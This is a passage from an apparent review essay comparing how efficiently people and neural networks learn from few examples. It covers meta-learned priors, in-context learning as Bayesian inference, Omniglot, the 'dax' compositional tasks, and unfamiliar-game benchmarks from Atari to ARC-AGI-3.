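Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for such networks, suggesting that a network might merely implement a symbolic mind, much as transistors implement a spreadsheet. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma. A network theory that can't explain systematicity is inadequate, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory. The second outcome counts against theorists who want to do without symbols, but not against the claim that networks can learn from few examples, because a network that implemented a language of thought could do what people do.

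Networks trained on one task at a time often fail to combine familiar rules in new ways. However, *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that a network trained on many related tasks did combine them in new ways, as people do, when it learned from its current input. This ability therefore seems to depend on a network's training.

### Causes and experiments

In 2017 the cognitive scientists Brenden Lake, Tomer Ullman, Joshua Tenenbaum and Samuel Gershman described what they thought such a stock of ideas contains. Infants already expect objects to persist and to be solid, and they understand that other people have goals. A child who watches an expert play an unfamiliar video game can therefore work out which objects are worth collecting before playing it. On this view, learning consists of using these ideas to build models of cause and effect, whereas the neural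 networks of the time mostly found patterns useful for prediction.

A barometer shows why the difference matters. A low reading predicts a storm, and a network trained on readings and weather records could forecast well from that pattern. Somebody who knows that air pressure moves the needle can work out, without any examples, that pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. In symbols, P(storm | the needle is low) differs from P(storm | someone pushes the needle low). Records of readings and weather are enough to estimate only the first probability.

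This is a real limit on what any learner, not only a neural network, can learn from passive records. It applies only loosely to a language model, whose training text includes explanations of barometers and reports of experiments. Lake and his colleagues expected that future networks might have causal models, and they left open whether infants inherit their early knowledge or learn it. Dreamer 4 has since learned a world model of one game, Minecraft. The argument is therefore strongest as a claim about what a fast learner has to know.

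The psychologist Alison Gopnik puts more weight on how children get their data. She holds that children explore and experiment, whereas language models pass on what people have already found. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) tells the folk tale of stone soup, in which travellers offer to make soup from a stone and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. The story is a good analogy for pretraining because people wrote nearly all of the training text.

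Experimenting can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Suppose that the program in the number game accepts every number up to some limit between 1 and 99. A player who chooses which numbers to test can try 50, then 25 or 75, and so on, halving the possibilities each time, and will find the limit in at most seven tries. A player who receives randomly chosen numbers, each marked as accepted or rejected, can't be certain of the limit until both the last accepted number and the first rejected one have come up, which takes 150 numbers on average. The second player needs about twenty times as much data, even though both have the same prior and reason equally well.

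Programs can experiment too. A reinforcement learner chooses its own actions, and a language model connected to a computer can write a program, run it and revise it based on the result. But choosing actions helps only if the actions are informative, and many reinforcement learners explore largely at random. Gopnik's contrast is more between learning by reading and learning by trying things out than between networks and brains.

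### What high skill proves

People who argue that learning from few examples needs a different kind of learner often cite Chollet's definition of intelligence, which divides skill by the prior knowledge and experience that went into it. Chollet explains that people readily credit a chess program with intelligence because they reason about it as they would about a person. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it and could presumably learn many other things. This inference fails for a program whose developers supplied the knowledge or unlimited practice. Chollet therefore holds that no single skill can demonstrate intelligence, except the skill of learning a broad range of new skills.

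*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence can be reduced to acquiring skills efficiently, but accepts that such efficiency is one sign of it. Even if accepted in full, the definition doesn't limit what a network could do, since one that learned many new tasks from little data and modest priors would score well. But because Chollet counts prior knowledge along with experience, a developer can't improve an existing network's score by moving data from the practice stage to an earlier stage and calling it a prior.

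### Training a prior into a network

Even an untrained network is biased towards simple functions. According to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the probability that a network computes a function f before training is roughly proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest description of f. About 2^K functions have a shortest description of K bits, so this bias almost exactly offsets the greater number of complicated functions. If the bias were slightly weaker, such as 2^(−0.9K), the 100-bit functions would together be about 1,000 times as probable as the simplest ones, and the network would usually fit its examples with a needlessly complicated function.

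However, a general preference for simplicity is not enough for the number game. "Powers of two" is a short description only for someone who already has the idea of a power. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to give a network more specific expectations. They used formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. A Bayesian model generated thousands of these languages, favouring those with short descriptions. They then trained the network by meta-learning, which is training on many tasks so that new ones take less data.

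Each round of this training has an inner and an outer step. A copy of the network first trains on a few strings from one language by ordinary gradient descent, which changes its weights from w to w′. The copy then tries to predict other strings from the same language. Its errors serve to correct the original network:

w ← w − β · ∂L_test(w′)/∂w,

where L_test is the loss on those other strings and β is the learning rate. The outer step doesn't teach the original network that particular language. It moves the starting weights to a place from which a few examples will teach the next language better.

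After 25,000 rounds, McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 languages it had not seen. It learned them from about as few examples as a Bayesian program designed for the purpose, while the same network without meta-learning needed roughly ten times as many. The network was also much faster, taking at most two and a half minutes to learn a language, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

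The benefit for English was much smaller. The researchers used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, and measured perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the next word is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Meta-learning lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67. The largest improvement, from 57.4 to 51.2, came in a small network trained on 1/32 of the text. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* disputes that these simulations show rapid learning of English.

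Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) question whether the network acquired a prior. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, they repeated the meta-learning with sets of languages that favoured complicated rules, and the network learned new languages just as well. In some cases a single language could replace 5,000. If the network had taken on the Bayesian model's prior, it should have expected that one language everywhere and failed on the rest. The researchers conclude that meta-learning had built useful mechanisms into the network, such as a counter that can check whether a string has as many Bs as As. The benefit disappeared in a type of network that can't form counters. On their account, the network had acquired something like the reusable parts that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought a mind must have.

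*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the network counts, using a language whose strings are n As followed by n Bs. McCoy and Griffiths had scored the network on the 25 most frequent strings, which are all short, and its score was perfect after training on 1,000 examples. The longest training example had 16 As. Well and colleagues tried every length up to 1,000, and the network predicted the end of the string correctly only up to 38. With 100,000 training examples, it reached 45. The Bayesian program had found the rule, so it would be right at any length.

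Under the grammar that produced the examples, the chance of a string with more than 38 As is (2/3)³⁸, or about one in 5 million. Errors on such strings therefore add almost nothing to the training loss, and gradient descent hardly corrects them. The network could represent an exact counter, so the errors come from what it learned. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training after 6 to 15 passes through the examples, and when Well and colleagues continued, predictions of new strings got worse. They argue that a true prior would have kept restraining the network, whereas the effect of good starting weights fades with training.

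These criticisms weaken the claim that the network adopted a Bayesian prior, but not the finding that the right earlier training greatly reduced the number of examples the same network needed. That finding matters more for the comparison with people.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

A network can also apply a prior without changing its weights. Suppose that a network trains on the results of coin tosses from many different coins, with every degree of bias equally common. To predict the next toss well, it has to work out from the tosses so far what sort of coin it is dealing with. The prediction that minimises the average loss is the Bayesian one, and for k heads in n tosses it is

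(k + 1) / (n + 2).

After three heads in a row, for example, a well-trained network should give heads a probability of 4/5. If nearly all the coins in training had been fair, its estimate should stay close to 1/2. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* uses this kind of slow training to explain why a network can then learn quickly from its input while its weights stay fixed.

Text works in a similar way, because a document usually keeps to one subject and style. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model learns to infer what kind of document its input comes from, and that it uses the worked examples in a prompt as evidence for this inference. They made a small artificial set of documents that were consistent in this way, and networks trained on it learned from examples in their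 input. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from small artificial settings to large language models.

The theory also explains how a learner can identify one task among many from a few examples. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes a result in which the error from inferring the task is at most log(N)/τ, where N is the number of possible tasks and τ is the length of the input. Going from a thousand possible tasks to a million only doubles this limit. As in the number game, a learner can handle many possibilities with few examples, provided that the right one is among them.

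Real models fit the theory only approximately. The networks of Xie and colleagues were sensitive to the order of the examples, which a learner that treated them as independent picks would ignore. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, gave the number game to o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024. After one example it accepted little beyond that number, although with four examples it came about as close to Tenenbaum's model as people did. The rule that best fit its answers ignores priors and chooses the smallest set containing the examples, so if the only example is 16, the set is just 16.

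Part of this difference may come from averaging. The human figures combine the answers of at least nine people, who may each have had a different rule in mind, while the figures for o1-mini combine ten runs of one model. When people are confident in different answers, their average can look like the judgment of one person who is appropriately uncertain. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-8B generalised even less well than o1-mini, but all four models are now old, and the instructions to o1-mini encouraged it to answer directly.

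### What is left of a difference in kind

*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) argues that meta-learning can capture any behaviour that a Bayesian model captures. If so, learning a rule from four examples can't by itself show that people are a different kind of learner. Griffiths and colleagues (2024) regard "Bayesian" and "neural network" as descriptions at different levels of analysis, so the two may not be rivals. A brain could carry out Bayesian inference with neurons, just as a calculator does arithmetic with transistors.

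One remaining argument for a difference in kind is that machines may need far more training than people to acquire a good prior. McCoy and Griffiths's network practised on 25,000 languages before it could learn a new one from a handful of strings, and no child does that. People might inherit a way of learning that lets them acquire good priors with less training, but we can't tell from theory how much they inherit. Children may also guess grammar well partly because languages have adapted to the guesses of earlier children, so their priors need not be as remarkable as they seem. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* discusses Bayesian models in which each generation learns its language from the one before. After enough generations in these models, the original language leaves no trace, and the learners' prior alone determines which languages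 are common.

Another argument concerns whether a learner can apply a rule to much longer inputs. Someone who understands "as many Bs as As" can check a string of a thousand letters with pencil and paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed people's failures on very complicated sentences to limited memory, and giving people pencil and paper is a way to test that explanation. A fair test of a language model would allow it similar help. If it writes a short program that counts the letters, it has stated the rule exactly, even though a symbolic system then applies it.

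The hardest case for every theory is one where the right hypothesis is not among those being considered. Suppose the accepted numbers are 2, 34, 46 and 60. Tenenbaum's model would settle on something like "even numbers", but a person might eventually notice that none of their English names contains the letter "e". Only 19 numbers up to 100 have this property, so for anyone who thinks of it, the examples favour it over "even numbers" by 48 to 1. Bayes' rule weighs such a hypothesis correctly once someone has thought of it, but provides no way to come up with it. Researchers have built programs that use a language model to propose hypotheses in English and Bayes' rule to weigh them. Only experiments can measure whether people or networks are better at coming up with the right hypothesis, and how many examples each needs first.

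## Laboratory experiments that give people and networks the same task

One of the best-known laboratory comparisons tests how well people and programs recognise a written character after seeing it once. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) compiled Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 writing systems. In the main test, the learner sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find another copy of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. Guessing would be wrong 95 per cent of the time. Forty adults were wrong 4.5 per cent of the time, although they answered quickly and had no reward for accuracy. An ordinary image network trained on 30 other alphabets was wrong 13.5 per cent of the time, and a network designed to compare pairs of images was wrong 8.0 per cent of the time.

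The researchers' own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), which is not a neural network, had an error rate of 3.3 per cent. BPL represents a character as instructions for drawing it, which specify the strokes, their order and how they join. Given one image, it searches for instructions that could have produced the image, then calculates how probable each of the 20 candidates would be if somebody had followed the same instructions. When the researchers limited the program to a single stroke per character, its error rate rose to 14.0 per cent.

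People and BPL also each drew nine new copies of a character from one example, and judges tried to pick out the machine's set. They were right 52 per cent of the time, and only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than guessing. When people and BPL invented new characters in the style of a foreign alphabet, judges were right 49 per cent of the time.

BPL is good evidence that a program can learn a character from one example, but its designers gave it an advantage over the networks by building in the idea of a pen stroke and training it on recordings of people's pen movements. The networks trained only on finished images.

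The networks' scores soon improved, partly because researchers made the test easier. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the first three years of work. Many teams had switched to choosing among characters from different alphabets, which look less alike, and had quadrupled the number of training characters by rotating them. One leading method had an error rate of 4.0 per cent on this version but 13.7 per cent on the original, no better than the ordinary network of 2015. Another network beat the human score on characters from a single alphabet, with an error rate of 1.5 per cent, but only after training on rotated and distorted copies. The review found much less progress on drawing and inventing characters, and no new program that had attempted all the tasks together. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020)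 then tested one partly neural system on four of the tasks.

Researchers have mostly kept to the generous conditions. *A Novel Lightweight Multi-Scale Branching Encoder for Few-Shot Image Classification* (2026) reports that a 2022 method was 98.7 per cent accurate when choosing among 20 characters. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) still uses 1,298 characters for training, drawn from a pool of all 50 alphabets, while most people know one alphabet or a few. Networks can therefore recognise a new character from one example if they have practised on enough others, but the high scores don't show that they could do so with as little practice as a person.

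General-purpose models have had trouble with the same characters on a different task. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) showed models two images and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. With the characters, GPT-5.2 was right 75.6 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. With photographs of objects, they scored 99.5 and 92.7 per cent respectively. The researchers conclude that the models rely on familiar content and are poor at comparing the shapes themselves.

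Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because both models did worse on handwritten English letters, at about 68 per cent, than on Omniglot. Models also did better when asked whether two images contained the same object, so the word "rotate" may have caused some of the errors. Newer models have since replaced both of these, and comparing two shapes is different from learning a new one.

### How people and networks learn new objects

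Omniglot records only whether a choice is right, not how the learner arrived at it. In the matched experiment described earlier, Huber and colleagues tested learners after every round of practice with three families of unfamiliar objects. Each image appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and the participant chose one of the three families. During practice, participants saw the correct answer after a mistake. Each network repeated the whole course 20 times, starting from the same weights each time.

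After six rounds, the seven people in the analysis classified 75.4 per cent of the new images correctly. The three older networks averaged 74.6 per cent in their best round, and the three newer ones 83.1 per cent. Data efficiency, measured as the gain in accuracy on new images per practice image, was similar for people and networks. But the older networks at their best classified 92.3 per cent of the practice images correctly, compared with 79.0 per cent for the people.

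Huber and colleagues call this kind of difference the generalisation lag:

ΔG = the average, over the rounds, of (accuracy on practice images − accuracy on new images).

A network that gets 80 per cent of the practice images and 60 per cent of the new ones right in a round has a lag of 0.20 for that round. The researchers left out rounds before the learner had learned anything and rounds after its accuracy on new images had begun to fall. The average lag across the remaining rounds was 0.002 for people and between 0.048 and 0.256 for the networks. Networks with more weights or higher ImageNet scores did not have consistently smaller lags.

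The lag is better evidence of the kind of learning than a final score is. If networks learned the same way as people but more slowly, they would have scored lower on both sets of images, with no gap between the two sets.

However, the networks lagged only behind their own practice scores, and the newer ones ended with higher scores than the people on new images. The lag may therefore reflect better memory for the practice images as much as poorer generalisation. An adult can hardly memorise 36 similar shapes from glimpses of a third of a second, whereas training can adjust millions of a network's weights to fit them. The experiment also used only one learning rate and one set of objects, and Huber and colleagues recommend trying others.

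A learner that can change only a few of its weights can memorise less. Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *How well do rudimentary plasticity rules predict adult visual object learning?*, built 2,408 such learners and compared them with 70 adults. The task was to tell two unfamiliar computer-generated objects apart by pressing F for one and J for the other. Participants saw each image for about 200 milliseconds, made a choice, and then found out whether it was right. The experiment used 64 pairs of objects, with 100 trials per pair. The size, position, angle and background varied and no image appeared twice, so every trial tested generalisation.

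Each of the artificial learners had two stages. In the first, a network already trained on ImageNet turned the image into a list of numbers, x, and the weights of this network never changed. The second stage had a list of weights, w, for each button. It multiplied each list by x and chose the button with the higher total. The feedback then changed the weights:

w ← w + βx.

When β is positive, a similar image will give that button a higher total next time. The researchers took x from 344 network layers and combined each with seven rules for calculating β from the feedback.

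The choice of rule explained less than 0.1 per cent of the variation in how closely the artificial learning curves matched the human ones, while the choice of layer explained 99.8 per cent. The best combinations of rule and layer did worse on the same pairs of objects as people did, and by the hundredth trial many were at least as accurate as people. Much of an adult's ability to learn new objects could therefore come from a very simple rule, provided that earlier experience has already produced good visual features.

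The simple rules didn't account for people's accuracy on the first few trials. People had to guess on the first trial, were right 65 per cent of the time on the second, and needed four examples to reach 75 per cent. All 2,408 artificial learners were less accurate than people over the first five trials. In a second experiment, people and the artificial learners practised with a single image of each object and then had to recognise altered versions. People recognised the objects almost perfectly when the position or background changed. The best of the artificial learners did worse than people when the object changed size or when the image was blurred, noisy or had pixels missing.

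Some of the human lead may have come from practice with similar tasks. Lee and DiCarlo report in *An empirical assay of view-invariant object learning in humans*, an earlier version of the study, that each participant in the first experiment began with four warm-up tasks using objects from the same software. Half of the participants then completed at least 61 of the 64 tasks. Someone on their fiftieth pair may have learned what usually distinguishes such objects, but the artificial learners started every pair afresh. The artificial learners' unchanging first stage is also a simplification. Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) report in *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex* that training monkeys on objects changes a late stage of their visual system.

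Children have had less time to build up visual experience. *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning* compared 24 children aged five to seven with a small image network. The children learned six invented categories with names such as "modi", each defined by shape, size or surface pattern. For each category they saw six pairs of objects for six seconds a pair, and an adult named the category for one, three or all six pairs. The children then had to find the category's members among 12 new objects. The table gives the proportion of correct answers when the two objects in a pair were easy to compare.

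| Defining feature | Children, one named pair | Network, one named pair | Children, six named pairs | Network, six named pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Pattern | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Size | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The children were better than the network at shape and, with one named pair, worse at size. Their lead at shape fits children's well-known tendency to assume that things with the same name have the same shape. Their weakness at size was clearest when the objects in a pair also differed in other ways. In that case, they scored 0.48 even with six named pairs, while the network scored 1.00. Which learner appeared to need far fewer examples therefore depended on whether the experiment tested shape or size.

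The children and the network saw the same pictures, but other conditions differed. When a pair had no name, the children heard only "Look at these!", whereas the network received a signal indicating whether the two objects belonged to the same category. The network also went through the training images 200 times. The scoring may have favoured the children, because the study defines their score as the proportion of the six category members they found, so a child who picked all 12 objects would have scored 1.00. The contrast between shape and size is more convincing than any single figure, since none of these problems would obviously reverse the order of the features.

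### Combining words in new ways

Someone who learns a new verb, "dax", can understand "dax twice" without further examples. *Human few-shot learning of compositional instructions* (Lake, Linzen and Baroni, 2019) uses this example to introduce a weakness of networks that Lake and Baroni had demonstrated the year before with a test called SCAN. In SCAN, a network has to turn a command such as "walk twice" into the actions WALK WALK. In one version of the test, the training commands combine the other verbs in many ways, but "jump" appears only on its own. The network then has to carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice".

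Standard networks fail this task almost completely. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained one that made no errors on new commands of the kinds it had practised, but was wrong on 99.27 per cent of the commands that combined "jump" with other words.

Lake and Baroni also gave people and networks an invented language in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. These examples use its words:

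| Instruction | Circles |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| dax fep | red, red, red |
| wif blicket dax | green, red, green |
| dax kiki lug | blue, red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue, green, red, green |

The examples are enough to work out the meaning of "lug blicket wif kiki dax fep". "Fep" repeats the colour before it three times. "Blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second. "Kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right, and the last example shows that the swap comes after everything else. The left side, "lug blicket wif", gives blue, green, blue, and the right side, "dax fep", gives red, red, red. Swapping them gives red, red, red, blue, green, blue.

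Thirty adults took the test online, and the researchers excluded five who failed attention checks. The other 25 learned from 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and took 23 minutes on average. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7 per cent of the time. Many of their mistakes followed a pattern, such as giving every word its own colour or forgetting to swap the two sides.

The same habits appeared when 29 other adults guessed what seven instructions meant without seeing any examples. Seventeen of them gave each word one colour and kept the colours in the order of the words. So people came to the experiment with expectations about how a language works, and these helped them with some words and misled them about others.

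A network trained only on the 14 examples got every question wrong in all ten attempts. Lake and Baroni then used meta-learning: they generated 100,000 small languages, each with its own words and rules, and trained a network of 1.4 million weights to answer questions about each language from examples in its input. They kept the weights fixed when they tested the network on the original language. In the best of ten runs, its most probable answer was right for every question. When the researchers sampled answers from the network's probabilities, 82.4 per cent were right, close to the human figure. A similar method reduced the error rate on "jump" from 99.27 to 0.22 per cent.

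This is strong evidence that an ordinary network can combine words in new ways after suitable training. The similarity to human mistakes is weaker evidence, because the researchers deliberately put such mistakes into about a fifth of the training answers. The network also needed a great deal of practice, going through the 100,000 languages 50 times. A person who spent 23 minutes on each language, for 15 hours a day, would take seven years to go through them once. Lake and Baroni say that children don't learn this way, though they think practice may also help children get better at combining words.

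The network failed on every SCAN command that required a longer sequence of actions than any in training. Lake and Baroni accept that meta-learning works only when a new task resembles the practice tasks, but they report that their best network inferred some rules that were not part of its training.

Critics think the limits are too tight for the network to count as a model of human thought. Woydt and Wüst (2025) argue in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that such networks can do these tasks, if at all, only under a very narrow definition of meta-learning. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) found in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* that Lake and Baroni's network struggled with rules even slightly different from those it had practised. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title,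 that a network may rearrange familiar pieces without a general ability to build new meanings from parts.

These objections don't overturn the result on the invented language, but they limit what we can conclude from it. The comparison with people is also hard to complete, because nobody knows which rules an adult has never practiced. For example, most adults have reversed the order of things many times before they see the word "kiki".

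*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes a task in which people learn rules better when related examples come in blocks than when they are mixed together. A meta-trained network showed the same advantage when it learned from examples in its input. But blocks cause catastrophic forgetting when a network learns by changing its weights.

Kumar, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning*, looked for a way to tell whether a learner is using a rule or only the patterns that the rule produces. Their task was to uncover all the red tiles on a seven-by-seven board while uncovering as few blue ones as possible. The red tiles on some boards followed a rule, such as symmetry or forming a rectangle. The researchers made a second set of boards with very similar statistics but no such rule.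 To do this, they trained a network to predict a hidden tile from all the others, then started with a random board and repeatedly hid one tile and replaced it according to the network's prediction.

People did better on the boards that followed a rule than on the imitations, while meta-trained networks did slightly better on the imitations. People also beat the networks on the rule-based boards but lost to them on the imitations. This suggests that the networks had learned something other than the rules, even though they had practised on boards that followed them. But a network had produced the imitations, so they may have contained patterns that are especially easy for networks to learn. The people had no training on the boards and relied on what they already knew about shapes.

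### Matching the task but not the past

In all of these experiments, people and networks do the same task but start with different experience. The adults who took the Omniglot test had been reading and drawing since childhood. The networks in the experiment by Huber and colleagues had trained on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million labelled photographs. At one photograph a second, a person could look through them all in about 22 waking days. By that measure, the networks had much less visual experience than the adults, which makes it more impressive that their data efficiency was similar. But the networks had a label for every photograph, and people get no labels for most of what they see.

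Experimenters can't remove an adult's earlier experience, but they can vary how much training a program gets. Lake and colleagues retrained their programs on five alphabets instead of 30, which is closer to what most people know. BPL's error rate rose only from 3.3 per cent to about 4.2 per cent, while the ordinary network's rose from 13.5 to about 23 per cent. In the 2019 review, the leading meta-learning method's error rate rose from 13.7 to about 30 per cent. Comparing learners at two levels of training is more informative than comparing them at one, because it measures how much each depends on earlier practice. BPL needed less practice because its designers had supplied the idea of strokes, so the result doesn't show how a learner could acquire that idea with little training.

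Models trained on web data may already have trained on the test. Omniglot has been public since 2015, and Lake and Baroni put the full set of human and machine answers to their invented language online. A high score from a new model could therefore come partly from memory. Changing the words and colours would prevent the model from recalling an answer, but it might still have trained on hundreds of puzzles with the same kinds of rules.

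Researchers can reduce the influence of adults' prior knowledge by choosing tasks where it helps little, or by disguising familiar objects so that people can't recognise them.

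## Unfamiliar video games: how fast people and machines work out hidden rules

In most of these experiments, somebody chose the examples and told the learner what they meant. The player of an unfamiliar video game has to work out the rules by trying things. Because a computer can count every try, games are a convenient way to measure how much experience a learner needs.

In the best-known early comparison, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (2015), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at the company DeepMind trained a network called DQN on 49 games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. DQN received only the screen image and the score, and it began learning each game with random weights. After about 924 hours of play per game, it reached at least 75 per cent of a professional games tester's score on 29 of the games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours.

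Lake, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Gershman examined one of these games, Frostbite, in their 2017 article. The player jumps between floating pieces of ice, and each successful jump adds a block to an igloo. The player must get inside the finished igloo before freezing, while avoiding crabs, birds and a bear. DQN scored less than a tenth as much as the tester. A later version of the program was barely better than random play after 5 hours. It reached about 8 per cent of the tester's score after 100 hours, 44 per cent after 200 and eventually 83 per cent.

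DQN had trouble partly because it explored by occasionally pressing keys at random, which very rarely completes an igloo. It also learned only which key was likely to lead to more points. Lake and his colleagues pointed out that a person who knows Frostbite could immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by as little as possible. DQN would have to train again for each new goal.

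Beginners learn these games much faster than DQN did. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) studied people learning four of them, including Frostbite. The players did well within minutes, whereas the best programs of the time needed hundreds of hours. People did even better early on at Frostbite if they first read the manual or watched somebody else play for a couple of minutes, but DQN could not use either kind of help.

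### Taking away what people know

Adults bring expectations to a new game, such as that ladders can be climbed and spikes hurt. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much these expectations help. They made a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids enemies and fetches a key, then changed its appearance while keeping the rules mostly the same. Different people played each version.

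People finished the original game in less than two minutes. When plain coloured blocks replaced the pictures, so that nobody could recognise a ladder or an enemy, they took more than twice as long. They were slower still when misleading pictures made dangerous things look attractive. Other versions hid which parts of the screen were objects, or which surfaces a player could walk on or climb. In another, things of the same kind no longer looked alike, so learning about one ladder didn't help with the next. When the researchers removed all these visual clues at once, people needed over 20 minutes.

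Dubey and colleagues concluded that the most general expectations matter most. Expecting the screen to contain objects, and expecting objects that look alike to behave alike, helps more than knowing what a key is for. The researchers also changed how the game worked, for example by turning gravity sideways, and this slowed people down too.

A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for novelty needed about 4 million actions to solve the original game, compared with about 3,000 for people. Most of the disguises made little difference to the program because it had no prior knowledge of objects such as ladders. It was slower when things of the same kind looked different, probably because image networks of this type apply what they learn about one patch of the screen to similar patches elsewhere.

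These figures give a rough estimate of how much recognising things helped people. At the same rate of pressing keys, 20 minutes is about 33,000 actions. The program needed roughly 1,300 times as many actions as people in the original game and about 100 times as many in the fully disguised one. Visual knowledge therefore explains a factor of about ten, but most of the gap remains. People playing the disguised version still knew that the keys controlled something on the screen, that a game has a goal, and that repeating an action usually has the same effect. They could also form a guess and test it.

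### Giving a program the same expectations

If such expectations explain the rest of the gap, a program that has them should learn about as fast as a person. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues built one, EMPA ("exploring, modeling and planning agent"), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021). EMPA starts with the ideas that a game contains kinds of objects, that something may happen when two objects touch, and that certain events win or lose the game, but it has to learn the specifics of each game.

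EMPA keeps a set of possible rules, such as "the blue things destroy the player" or "the game is won when no green things are left", and uses Bayes' rule to update their probabilities after each event. To explore, it aims to touch something whose effect is still unknown. It then uses its current rules to simulate possible moves and picks a promising plan. When something happens that the rules didn't predict, it revises them and plans again.

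On 90 simple Atari-style games, EMPA learned at close to human speed, usually within minutes of play. Deep reinforcement learners that started from random weights needed far more experience to learn the games, when they learned them at all. Versions of EMPA that explored more randomly did worse, which supports the argument that a learner can save a great deal of data by choosing its own experiments.

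But EMPA had help that people didn't. It received a list of the objects on the screen with their types and positions, so it never had to find objects in a picture. The researchers had also written the games in a language very similar to the one EMPA uses for its rules, so the right hypothesis was always among those the program could consider, as in Tenenbaum's model of the number game. The result is strong evidence that these expectations are enough for fast learning in such games, but it doesn't show how a learner could get them without a programmer.

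Researchers have also reduced the data a network needs without giving it any rules. EfficientZero V2, which Wang, Liu and colleagues described in 2024, starts each game with random weights and learns a world model from its own play. It uses this model to look several moves ahead, and it trains repeatedly on past experience. The usual test allows 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games, with one decision every four frames. At 60 frames a second, that is a little under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the professional tester had.

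Researchers report the results as

(program's score − random play) / (person's score − random play),

so that 0 per cent is no better than pressing keys at random and 100 per cent equals the person. EfficientZero V2 averaged 243 per cent over the 26 games, and its median was 129 per cent. In 2015 DQN had needed over 400 times as much play and still fell short of the tester on many games. Most of the difference therefore came from how the early programs learned, and not from something that all networks lack.

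The average includes some large failures, though. In Private Eye, a detective searches a city for stolen objects and returns them to their owners. The human score is nearly 70,000, and EfficientZero V2 got about 100, which is 0.1 per cent on this scale. A learner can't learn what leads to rewards until it has found one. The 26 games also leave out Montezuma's Revenge, which is notorious for requiring a long series of correct moves before the first points, though a person playing it sees a key and goes to fetch it.

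### Games without instructions

Atari games are a poor test for a language model because its training text includes guides to all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, therefore commissioned 135 new games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how the foundation's designers made the games and tested them on people.

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. Nobody tells the player the rules or even the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned in earlier ones. The designers tried to rely only on "core knowledge", such as that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects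 pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", which makes the games much like Dubey's version with coloured blocks.

The designers also checked whether the games differed from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Random play was not supposed to solve a level more than once in 10,000 attempts, although the tutorial levels could be easier.

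The foundation tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco on 414 candidate games. Each person had one attempt per game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game solved. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two people finished every level.

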